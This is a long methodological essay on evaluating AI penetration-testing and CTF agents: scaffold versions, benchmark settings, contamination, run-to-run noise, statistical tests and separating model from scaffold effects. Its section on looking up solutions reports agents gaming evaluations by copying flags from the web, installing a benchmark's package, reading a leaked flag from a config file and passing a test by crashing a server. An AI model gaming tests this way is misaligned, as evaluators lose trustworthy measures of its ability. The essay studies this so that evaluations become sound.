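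### Versions of the agent software

A scaffold under active development can change between runs as much as the model does. In *ClawProBench*, Xiao (2026) tested this with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use tools such as a browser, files and messages. Xiao ran four models on four OpenClaw releases, with three trials of each of 68 workplace tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine correctness with how well and how efficiently the agent worked.

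| Model | March 2026 release | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.662 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.670 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.639 | 0.614 | 0.666 | 0.639 |

DeepSeek's score rose by 0.052 between the April and May releases, and the number of tasks it passed in all three trials went from 15 to 25. The largest gap between any two models on the same release was 0.041, so for these four models, the choice of release could matter as much as the choice of model. Newer releases weren't consistently better, and GLM-5 Turbo did slightly worse with each one.

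Some of this movement is probably chance, because there is only one result for each model and release. The tasks weren't security tasks, and Xiao does not attribute the shifts to any particular change in the software. Switching to a different program had a somewhat larger effect, with differences of up to 0.072 for the same model.

Dhakal and colleagues used products of this kind as baselines. They ran version 0.142.5 of Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, and recorded the versions of the two other agents they tested. Anyone who repeats their experiment should install those versions, since the latest Codex would be a different baseline.

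### Small settings with very large effects

The largest effects of evaluation settings on scores appear in question-answering tests. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They found several choices in the evaluation software that each changed a score by more than 80 percentage points without any change in the model.

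On one benchmark, the software cut off each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its output ended before it had given any answers. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 points.

On another, the software allowed only five tokens per answer. Microsoft's Azure service requires a limit of at least 16 for GPT-5.4, so every request failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

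In a third case, the model Gemma-4 gave 1,000 answers, but the software could read only two, both of which were correct. The benchmark excludes unreadable answers from the total, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, its score would be 0.2%.

These are the extreme cases, and the first two each affected only one of the ten models. When Berriche and colleagues compared different ways of extracting an answer from the same text, the largest effect was 79.7 points but the median was 1.3. Even so, standardizing the settings moved nine of the ten models by at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The standard settings also involve judgment calls, so the new rankings aren't necessarily correct.

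Berriche and colleagues did not test agents, but an old scaffold could fail in the same ways with a newer model. For example, o1-preview often returned nothing under Cybench's original token limit. Researchers would suspect a fault if the score were near zero, but they could easily attribute a smaller drop to the model being weaker.

Rebuilding the original settings from a paper is often impossible. Berriche and colleagues tried to establish 72 settings for the eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. In one case, the paper specified a temperature of 1.0, but the code always picked the most likely token. This made a difference of 40 points for one model. Researchers rerunning a baseline therefore need the original code and should check it against the paper.

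### Contamination

Even a perfectly restored benchmark may be easier for a newer model because of contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or their solutions. The NYU challenges date from 2017 to 2023, and competitors have published solutions, known as write-ups, to many of them. A newer model's training data usually extends to a later date, so it may include more of this material. Part of an old agent's improvement on a rerun could then come from memorization.

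If the new agent and the baseline use the same model, contamination can raise both scores. It should therefore inflate the scores more than the gap between them, unless one agent's prompts draw out more memorized material.

Lee and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing results on the old NYU benchmark with results from their five live competitions, held in 2025. Two agents, each run with three models, solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of the old ones. Every pairing of model and agent did better on the old benchmark.

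Either contamination or harder challenges would explain this. Lee and colleagues checked the difficulty using CTFtime, a site that gives each competition a weight based on participation, results and votes. The live events had an average weight of 39.6, against 31.6 for the NYU events, so they were harder on average by this measure, though Lee and colleagues regard the two groups as broadly comparable. They acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations and call their analysis suggestive. It might have helped to include a model whose training data ended partway through the NYU period, because a sharp drop on the challenges published after that point would have been better evidence of contamination.

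Scores from live competitions also can't serve as lasting baselines. Write-ups usually appear soon after an event, so a group can't later test its own agent under the same conditions as an older one. It has to run both agents at the same event. Lee and colleagues' software makes this practical by letting several agents share one team account without seeing which challenges the others have solved.

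In a second test, Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on its own reasoning. The number of NYU challenges it solved fell from 26 to 17 with GPT-4.1 and from 23 to 18 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a combined drop from 49 to 35 out of 360.

Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that much of D-CIPHER's success came from contamination. I find this test less convincing than the live competitions. A model can't reliably distinguish a remembered solution from general knowledge, and an instruction to avoid "any pre-trained knowledge" might also make it less likely to use ordinary security techniques. Some of the drop could also be chance.

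### Looking up solutions during a run

An agent with internet access can look up a solution instead of remembering it. This is a separate problem from contamination and can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model.

Lee and colleagues built a version of D-CIPHER with a web search tool and instructed it to begin every challenge with a search. With this change, D-CIPHER's average score across the three models on the NYU challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 successes out of 540. The logs contained 71 cases of what they call cheating. In 63 the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a write-up. In one case, the agent installed a public Python package made for the benchmark and printed the flag from it.

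The 71 cases outnumber the 62 extra successes, so lookup could account for the whole improvement. But the agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many. They also point out that human competitors search the web for techniques all the time, so banning searches would make the test less realistic.

An agent without a search tool can still download web pages if it can run commands and has internet access. The original D-CIPHER runs in a container with internet access so that it can install software. Allowing access only to software repositories would not have stopped the agent that installed the benchmark's own package. It is safer to install the necessary tools beforehand and block all network access except to the challenge server.

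CAISI, the AI center of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found agents that looked up answers without any special instruction to search. In 2025 it used a language model to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, then had people check the successful cases. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved challenges by finding flags or write-ups online in three instances, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. CAISI found no such cases among the other models, which were mostly older or less capable, though its tool could have missed some.

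Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but even one case can matter on a small benchmark. In a single pass over Cybench's 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, which equals D-CIPHER's lead over EnIGMA on Cybench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If newer models are better at finding existing solutions, rerunning a baseline with a newer model will tend to inflate the baseline's score.

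CAISI also found faults in the tests. Some agents discovered a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. CVE-Bench, another benchmark, requires agents to exploit a known software vulnerability, and its scoring program checks for a particular effect on the server. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would put the server in an endless loop. It passed by instead sending a stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

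### What fresh flags prevent

Dhakal and colleagues put a new random flag in each XBOW application before every run, so a flag that the model remembers from training or copies from a website is wrong. Doing the same on the NYU challenges would have invalidated the flags in the 63 cases of copying that Lee and colleagues found.

A new flag does not stop a model from remembering how to exploit the application, or an agent from following the steps in a write-up. It also does not help if the flag is readable in a configuration file.

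Fresh flags are also harder to add to some challenges. The flag in a web application is often just a line of text on the server, but the QR code puzzle described earlier encodes its flag in the numbers, so a researcher would have to generate a new file for each new flag. Dhakal and colleagues suggest two stronger tests: unpublished challenges, and altered versions of public ones that preserve the underlying vulnerability.

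## Repeating runs and judging whether a difference is real

A rerun will rarely match the published score exactly, even with the original model, challenges, software and budget, because an agent doesn't solve the same challenges every time. Before attributing a change in score to a model update, a researcher has to know how much the score varies between runs of the same model.

### How much identical runs differ

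Dhakal and colleagues gave each of their agents two passes over the XBOW benchmark, with one attempt at each of the 104 challenges per pass. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each pass, but only 59 of them were the same. Results flipped on another 22 challenges, with 11 solved only in the first pass and 11 only in the second. The totals matched because these gains and losses happened to cancel.

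| Agent and model | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Solved both times | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 22 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 44 | 23 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 39 | 26 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 74 | 18 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 6 |

Pi, another general coding agent, failed 19 challenges on the rerun that it had solved in the first pass and solved 7 that it had failed, so its score fell by 12 with no change in the settings. Codex's lead over Pi in the first pass was also 12.

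The flips give a rough measure of the noise. If challenges flip independently, the difference between two identical passes has a standard deviation of about the square root of the number of flips. For Codex with GPT-5 this is √22, or 4.7 challenges, so two identical passes could easily differ by as many as 9.

Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, found similar variation between runs outside security. They ran an unchanged financial research agent seven times on 18 questions and graded its answers against 149 criteria. The agent passed between 105 and 123 criteria per run, and between 15 and 28 changed from pass to fail or fail to pass from one run to the next. An automatic tuning program then accepted a change to the agent that added 7 passes, the same as the difference between the sixth and seventh unchanged runs. By the end of tuning, the agent had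 gained 14 percentage points on the 18 questions but only 1.5 on nine questions the program had not used, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +7.2.

Many CTF tasks are just as unpredictable. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes jointly tested two models repeatedly on 79 InterCode-CTF tasks. One model solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. By contrast, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) reports generally low variation in pilot runs on CTF challenges. That study gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints, and such scores probably vary less than all-or-nothing ones.

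The amount of noise also depends on the model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents had to diagnose the causes of system failures. With a weaker model, Luna, Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three identical passes. Across the agents tested, 32% to 36% of cases had mixed results with Luna, compared with 7% to 8% with the stronger Sol. A researcher who measured a baseline's noise with its original model should therefore measure it again with the new one.

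In the largest study of this kind, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on 500 software-engineering tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it should be larger on most security benchmarks, which have fewer tasks. If their tasks are equally unpredictable, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes 2.4 points on NYU CTF Bench's 200 challenges and 5.3 points on Cybench's 40.

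Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In one run it then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, which for DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% at a temperature of 1.0 to 20.4% at 0. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce noise.

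### Five attempts and one attempt

With several attempts at every task, a researcher can estimate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard estimator:

pass@k = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

N is the number of tasks, m is the number of attempts per task, cᵢ is the number of successes on task i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the m, all failed.

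If an agent solves a task in 2 of 5 attempts, the task contributes 2/5, or 40%, to pass@1. It contributes 1 − 3/10, or 70%, to pass@2, because 3 of the 10 possible pairs of attempts contain only failures.

The calculation needs the number of successes on each task, which a published pass@5 score does not include. For example, two agents could each solve 50 of 100 tasks under a five-attempt rule. If the first solves its 50 tasks on every attempt and the second solves each of its 50 only once in five attempts, their pass@1 scores are 50% and 10%.

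The same problem affects the 2024 NYU baseline, whose GPT-4 version solved 10 of 200 challenges with up to five attempts at each. If it made all five attempts every time, between 10 and 50 of its 1,000 attempts succeeded, so its single-attempt score could have been from 1% to 5%.

Changing k in pass@k can even reverse a ranking. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested agents on 250 defensive security tasks with four attempts at each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on pass@1 but slightly above it on pass@4 (73.6% vs. 72.8%). Extra attempts added little for GPT-6 Astra because it had mixed results, with some attempts succeeding and others failing, on only 44 tasks, compared with 92 for DeepSeek.

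### The interval for 26 against 38

The rerun NYU baseline solved 26 of 200 challenges with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and D-CIPHER solved 38. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.13 × 0.87 / 200 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 200) = 0.0365, or 3.65 points

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference:

6.0 ± 1.96 × 3.65 = −1.2 to +13.2 points

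The results are therefore compatible with D-CIPHER being anywhere from about 1 point worse than the old baseline to 13 points better. The best estimate is still that it is 6 points better, but the results are weak evidence that its design is better.

A benchmark of 200 challenges is simply too small to detect a gap of this size reliably in one pass. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed:

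N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (difference)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. σ² is the variance of the task-by-task difference between the agents. For true scores of 13% and 19%, N is about 580 if the agents' results are independent and about 295 if their correlation is 0.5.

The interval above reflects both chance within each run and the choice of challenges in the benchmark. More runs reduce only the uncertainty from chance. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and calculated that repeats could narrow an interval for performance on new problems by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Adding challenges therefore helps more than repeating runs when estimating how well an agent would do on other CTF challenges. But people usually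 rerun a baseline to check whether its score on the same benchmark has changed, and repeats are much more useful for that.

### Comparing runs task by task

The calculation for independent samples also doesn't account for both agents having attempted the same challenges. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the challenges that exactly one agent solved. If the agents were equally good, either agent would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these challenges.

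The table gives two invented breakdowns of the real totals, 26 and 38.

| Invented results | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents solved | 20 | 8 |
| Only the old baseline solved | 6 | 18 |
| Only D-CIPHER solved | 18 | 30 |
| Neither solved | 156 | 144 |
| McNemar p-value | 0.02 | 0.11 |

In case A, the agents' results differ on 24 challenges, of which D-CIPHER wins 18 and loses 6, a net gain of 12. About 2% of sets of 24 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In case B, the results differ on 48 challenges, of which D-CIPHER wins 30 and loses 18. The net gain is the same, but chance would produce a split this uneven much more often.

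For 25 or more disagreements, the software library described in *evalci* (2026) uses an approximation instead of the exact coin-toss calculation. In case B, the test statistic is (|30 − 18| − 1)² / 48 = 2.52, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.11 on the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

Udeshi and colleagues report only totals and category percentages, so readers can't tell how much the two agents' solved challenges overlap. The p-value would be 0.0005 if D-CIPHER solved every challenge that the old baseline solved, and 0.17 if the agents had no solved challenges in common. Without knowing the overlap, readers have to use the wider interval for independent samples. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired method typically needed about twice as many questions as McNemar's test.

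Even a small p-value from one pass per agent needs careful interpretation. Dhakal and colleagues report p = 0.023 for Codex against Pi in the first pass. But the same test applied to Pi's own two passes, with 19 losses and 7 gains, gives p = 0.03, even though the agent and settings were identical. That may be chance, because they ran seven configurations twice each, and with seven identical pairs, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is up to 30%. Something in OpenAI's service could also have changed between the passes. Codex led Pi by 12 challenges in the first pass and by 24 in the second, which is better evidence that it beats Pi.

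McNemar's test also fails if the items are not independent. Between two of Galeone and colleagues' identical runs, the finance agent went from pass to fail on 23 criteria and from fail to pass on 5. The test would give p = 0.0009, which looks like strong evidence of a change even though the runs were identical. The criteria for one question all depend on the same answer, so they tend to fail together. A researcher would make the same mistake by counting Cybench subtasks, or several attempts at one challenge, as separate items.

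When agents attempt each challenge more than once, it is better to calculate each agent's success rate on each challenge and take the difference. The permutation test described earlier then works if it randomly reverses the sign of each challenge's difference instead of shuffling dates.

### Planning a rerun

The number of repeats should depend on the size of the difference that matters. Bjarnason and colleagues' table of required runs follows from this approximation, where σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and δ is the difference to detect:

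runs per agent ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

At their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. At the σ of 2.4 points estimated above for NYU CTF Bench, a 6-point difference takes about 3 runs per agent, a 3-point difference about 10 and a 2-point difference about 22. These figures assume that σ is known. Two or three pilot runs give a first estimate, which can be checked against the flips between those runs.

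Five repeats is a common compromise. *Capture the Flags* (2026) uses five per challenge, with a limit of 200,000 tokens each, to keep the cost down. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, although going from five to ten would in theory narrow an interval by 29%.

The old and new agents should run at the same time. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evaluating penetration-testing agents, recommends running such comparisons in parallel or within the narrowest possible time window. Otherwise a provider's update, a redirected alias or heavy load on the service might affect only one of the agents. The endpoint tests described earlier can run in the same window.

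*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) reports 100 penetration-testing runs with Claude Sonnet 4, 39 of which ended early because Anthropic's service ran short of capacity. An early draft counted these errors as refusals. If a researcher had run the old agent that day and the new one a week later, the outage could have looked like an improvement in the agent.

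The researcher can also randomize which agent goes first on each challenge and shuffle the challenges before every pass. An outage, or a restriction the provider places on the account partway through, should then affect both agents about equally. Dhakal and colleagues ran their models one after another and list this among their study's limitations.

The researcher should save a row for every attempt, with the challenge, agent, start time, result, cost and reason for stopping. Dhakal and colleagues published such a table, with 1,456 rows. It lets readers apply McNemar's test themselves and list the challenges gained and lost. Reporting 30 challenges gained and 18 lost is more informative than reporting a net gain of 12, because the losses may point to a broken container or a new refusal.

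It also helps to decide what will count as a real difference before seeing the results. Galeone and colleagues wrote their rule before they opened the held-out questions. By that rule, the 1.5-point gain in accuracy was noise, but a separate effort to make the agent cheaper had worked. It cut the cost to about a third, a much larger change than the variation between identical runs. The rule for a security rerun should also cover attempts that end in a provider error, so that both agents get the same chance of a replacement attempt.

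### What a small budget can establish

Repeats are affordable on some benchmarks. One pass of Codex over XBOW cost $27.71 with GPT-5 and $69.53 with GPT-5.5, so five passes would cost about $140 or $350. Five passes of D-CIPHER over NYU CTF Bench would cost about $2,060.

Failed attempts account for much of the expense. With GPT-5.5, a failed attempt on XBOW cost $3.47 on average and a successful one $0.44. Repeating only the challenges that the agent failed costs less than repeating them all, but it biases the result: the score can rise but not fall, because the successes aren't retested.

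Conde and colleagues suggest running frequent tests on a cheaper subset of targets whose scores closely tracked the full benchmark's in past runs. The savings could pay for repeat runs. But a subset chosen from older agents' results may not track the full benchmark for a newer agent, so they recommend checking it periodically against the full set.

Two or three passes are enough to detect a large difference, such as Codex's gain of 26 XBOW challenges between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but not a small one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated one machine-learning task hundreds of times with several pairings of agent and model. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the pairings apart reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

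For studies with few runs, Conde and colleagues recommend reporting the p-value with an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread between runs. In one of their comparisons, with three runs per agent, d was 2.17, which they regard as a large effect even though the p-value of 0.058 missed the significance threshold. The large d is a good reason to do more runs, but it adds no independent evidence that the difference is real, because both numbers come from the same six scores.

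An agent that recovers a freshly planted flag by exploiting the application has shown, even in one attempt, that it can solve that challenge. Failures are much less conclusive, because an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

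## Separating the new agent's contribution from the newer model's

A new agent that beats a published baseline often also uses a newer model. Separating the two contributions takes four scores, one for each combination of old or new agent with old or new model. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports complete sets of four because it tests five penetration-testing agents on XBOW with the same models. The table shows two of the five, both multi-agent systems.

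| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestAgent (2024) | 34% | 49% |
| VulnBot (2025) | 39% | 45% |

The model effect is the change in score when the model changes and the agent stays the same. Here it is 15 points for PentestAgent and 6 for VulnBot. The agent effect is the change when the agent changes and the model stays the same. VulnBot is 5 points better than PentestAgent with GPT-4o and 4 points worse with GPT-5. The interaction is the amount by which the agent effect depends on the model:

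(45 − 49) − (39 − 34) = −9 points

If the agent and the model don't interact, the agent effect is the same for both models, and the agent and model effects add up to the total gain. When the interaction is large, the new agent's contribution depends heavily on the model, so it makes little sense to ask what the agent contributes without naming a model.

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise of four scores. The difference between two identical passes of Codex with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of about 4.7 challenges. If all four scores were single passes with that much noise, the interaction would have a standard deviation of √2 × 4.7, or 6.6 challenges. In that case, the 9 points on XBOW could easily be due to chance. Deng and colleagues report the best of three trials, so the noise in their table will differ somewhat.

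### When one of the four scores is missing

Suppose VulnBot's developers had copied PentestAgent's 34% with GPT-4o and run their own agent only with GPT-5. They would have reported an 11-point lead, although PentestAgent does better with GPT-5. There are two ways to divide those 11 points:

Change the model first: 34 → 49 → 45, so +15 for the model and −4 for the agent

Change the agent first: 34 → 39 → 45, so +5 for the agent and +6 for the model

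Averaging the two gives 10.5 points for the model and 0.5 for the agent. These add up to the correct total of 11, but the agent's effect is not 0.5 points with either model.

For a claim about current agents, the most important score comes from rerunning the old agent with the new model. When a provider withdraws the old model, researchers usually lose the chance to test the new agent with it. They can still measure the agent effect with the new model, but they can't tell whether the new agent's design would have helped the old model. For example, Udeshi and colleagues did not run D-CIPHER with the GPT-4 snapshots used for the 2024 baseline, so D-CIPHER's 6-point lead over the rerun applies only to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

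The missing score can be estimated from the other three, but such estimates can be off by several points. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) tested two ways of making them on public leaderboards for coding agents. The first works in percentage points, adding the model's average score to the scaffold's average and subtracting the overall average. The second adds effects on the log-odds scale, where a solve rate p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), so that a gain of 5 points counts for more near 95% than near 50%. For 36 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, the first method was off by 13.7 points on average and the second by 7.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the errors were 12.1 and 4.1 points.

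This improvement may not come entirely from using log-odds. The first method's simple averages count some effects twice, since a good model's average already includes the effect of the good scaffolds it ran in. Predicting each run from the average of the same model's other runs did about as well as the log-odds method, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points. An error of 4 to 7 points is as large as many of the leads in security papers, so an estimate can't replace the missing run.

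Leaderboards have this problem on a large scale. Of the 111 models in Bulut's SWE-bench data, 93 appear with only one scaffold, so the data can't be used to separate each of those models' contribution from its scaffold's. Across all runs, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability. In the part of the data where models and scaffolds overlap, scaffolds accounted for 14% and models for 81%. These shares depend on which models people submitted. A leaderboard that covers three years of models will show a larger model share than a comparison of two consecutive releases.

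### The XBOW experiment

Dhakal and colleagues kept a plain agent fixed while they changed its model. They chose Codex, which did best of the three general coding agents they ran with GPT-5. They tried two sets of security instructions, but these lowered its average from 70 challenges to 61 and 64 and raised its costs, so they kept the default prompt. This setup has no security-specific planner, attack-tree search or library of exploits.

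The unchanged agent averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. Each new model added 12.5 points, or 13 challenges. The table gives the results by type of vulnerability, averaged over two passes. Some challenges appear in more than one row.

| Vulnerability (challenges) | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side template injection (13) | 50.0% | 80.8% | 92.3% | 42.3 |
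| Arbitrary file upload (6) | 50.0% | 66.7% | 91.7% | 41.7 |
| Insecure deserialization (6) | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| Command injection (11) | 68.2% | 86.4% | 100.0% | 31.8 |
| Default credentials (18) | 58.3% | 72.2% | 88.9% | 30.6 |
| Insecure direct object reference (15) | 70.0% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 30.0 |
| Cross-site scripting (23) | 71.7% | 93.5% | 95.7% | 24.0 |
| Information disclosure (6) | 75.0% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 16.7 |
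| SQL injection (6) | 75.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 16.7 |
| Local file inclusion (6) | 58.3% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 16.7 |
| Privilege escalation (14) | 75.0% | 82.1% | 89.3% | 14.3 |
| Business logic (7) | 78.6% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 7.1 |

The largest gain was in server-side template injection, in which the attacker's input runs as code in the software that builds the page. Codex did slightly worse with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5 on local file inclusion (making a server reveal a file) and business logic (faults in an application's own rules). In two passes over 7 business-logic challenges, it succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts with GPT-5 and 10 of 14 with GPT-5.2. On local file inclusion, it succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts with GPT-5 and 6 of 12 with GPT-5.2.

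GPT-5.5 also had a higher spending cap than GPT-5, so some of the improvement could come from the larger budget. 89 of GPT-5.5's successes cost less than $0.75, the cap for GPT-5. Dhakal and colleagues don't specify whether this figure covers one pass or combines both. If it covers one pass, GPT-5.5 would have scored 85.6% under the lower cap, and about 18 of the 25 points of improvement would remain. If it combines both, it should be compared with the 81 challenges that Codex solved at least once with GPT-5, and the gain is only 8 challenges.

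Token use suggests that the budget was not the main reason for GPT-5.5's success. Over two passes, GPT-5.5 used 102.9 million tokens, compared with 183.7 million for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 used 289.1 million, 57% more than GPT-5, and the paper has no similar check on GPT-5.2's successes under the lower cap. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 may therefore come more from extra token use than the later gain to GPT-5.5 does.

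### MAPTA and PentestGPT V2

The plain agent's scores let us compare two published systems that used different models. MAPTA, by David and Gervais, solved 76.9% of XBOW with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2, by Deng and colleagues, solved 85.0% with GPT-5.2. PentestGPT V2 combines ready-made interfaces to 38 security tools with a memory store and a planner that estimates how hard each line of attack will be.

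PentestGPT V2 leads MAPTA by 8.1 points, but Codex gained 12.5 points from the same model upgrade with no change in its design. If MAPTA gained as much from GPT-5.2, it would score 89.4% and beat PentestGPT V2. That estimate is probably too high, because MAPTA had fewer unsolved challenges left than Codex did. Applying Codex's gain on the log-odds scale instead gives MAPTA 86.5%, practically a tie with PentestGPT V2. Both estimates assume that MAPTA would respond to the new model as Codex did, which nobody has tested.

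Dhakal and colleagues instead subtract the plain agent's score with the same model from each published score. They call the result the architecture residual:

MAPTA: 76.9 − 67.3 = 9.6 points

PentestGPT V2: 85.0 − 79.8 = 5.2 points

By this measure, MAPTA adds nearly twice as much to its model as PentestGPT V2 does. But Codex failed 32.7% of the challenges with GPT-5 and 20.2% with GPT-5.2, so PentestGPT V2 had less room to improve on it. Dividing each residual by Codex's failure rate with the same model gives nearly equal results, 29% for MAPTA and 26% for PentestGPT V2.

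The 85.0% is also the best of three runs. Deng and colleagues report a mean of 83%, which the last column uses because it is fairer to compare with Codex's average.

| | MAPTA | PentestGPT V2, best run | PentestGPT V2, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 76.9% | 85.0% | 83% |
| Codex with the same model | 67.3% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Residual in points | 9.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Residual as a share of Codex's failures | 29% | 26% | 16% |
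| Ratio of the odds of success | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Using the mean gives a residual of about three challenges. Dhakal and colleagues treat systems within 5 points of each other as practically comparable, and PentestGPT V2 falls within that range after this correction.

Points are more useful for estimating how many more challenges a system will solve. The share of failures is better for comparing designs across models, but it becomes unstable when there are few failures. Codex with GPT-5.5 failed only 8 challenges per pass, so one more success would count as 12.5% of its failures. The share is also a net figure, so MAPTA's 29% may combine gains on challenges Codex failed with losses on challenges Codex solved.

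A net figure can combine large differences in opposite directions across challenge types. With GPT-5, MAPTA solved 11 of 13 template-injection challenges, while Codex averaged 6.5. On cross-site scripting, MAPTA solved 13 of 23 and Codex averaged 16.5. Switching Codex to GPT-5.2 raised its template-injection average to 10.5, so the newer model alone nearly closed the gap with MAPTA on those challenges.

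### What the residuals include besides architecture

MAPTA's residual cannot come from cooperation between agents, because only one agent ran. The full system has a Coordinator that plans, Sandbox agents that carry out the plan and a Validation agent that tests the exploits. But David and Gervais (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* that they used only the Coordinator on XBOW, with one tool for shell commands and another for Python, and that a recovered flag replaced validation. In this form, MAPTA is similar to a plain coding agent.

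Reasoning effort may explain some of MAPTA's lead, since David and Gervais ran its GPT-5 at high effort, while Codex ran at medium. Higher spending is a less likely explanation, because MAPTA's whole run cost $21.38 and one pass of Codex cost $27.71. MAPTA's lower cost is a point in favor of its design, unless the higher effort setting led to shorter attempts.

Whether PentestGPT V2 beats plain Codex could depend on the reasoning setting. Deng and colleagues tested five systems on GPT-5.2 with and without its thinking mode, and turning it on raised every system's score by 7 to 9 points. Without it, PentestGPT V2 solved 76%, less than plain Codex's 79.8%. The XBOW paper gives the effort level for Codex's GPT-5 runs but not for its GPT-5.2 runs, so a reader can't tell which of PentestGPT V2's two scores is the better match.

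The costs are also hard to compare, because the $0.18 per challenge for PentestGPT V2 is a median and the $0.486 for Codex with GPT-5.2 is an average. Failed attempts are expensive and raise the average without changing the median much. MAPTA's median cost, for example, was $0.117, while its average was $0.206.

Giving Codex, the plain agent, a second attempt removes both leads. Codex solved 77.9% with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2 when the results of two passes are combined. But two GPT-5 passes cost about 2.6 times as much as MAPTA's single run, so this comparison favors Codex. A fair test would give both agents the same number of attempts, reasoning effort and spending limit.

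The choice of plain agent matters more than any of this. If Dhakal and colleagues had used Pi, which averaged 50.0% with GPT-5, MAPTA's residual would have been 26.9 points instead of 9.6. Deng and colleagues did use a weak plain agent, a version of PentestGPT V2 stripped down to shell access and simple prompting, which solved 54% with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode. Adding the tool interfaces raised this to 68%, the planner to 77% and the memory store to 85%. By this measure, the architecture adds 31 points, but by the comparison with Codex it adds at most 5.2.

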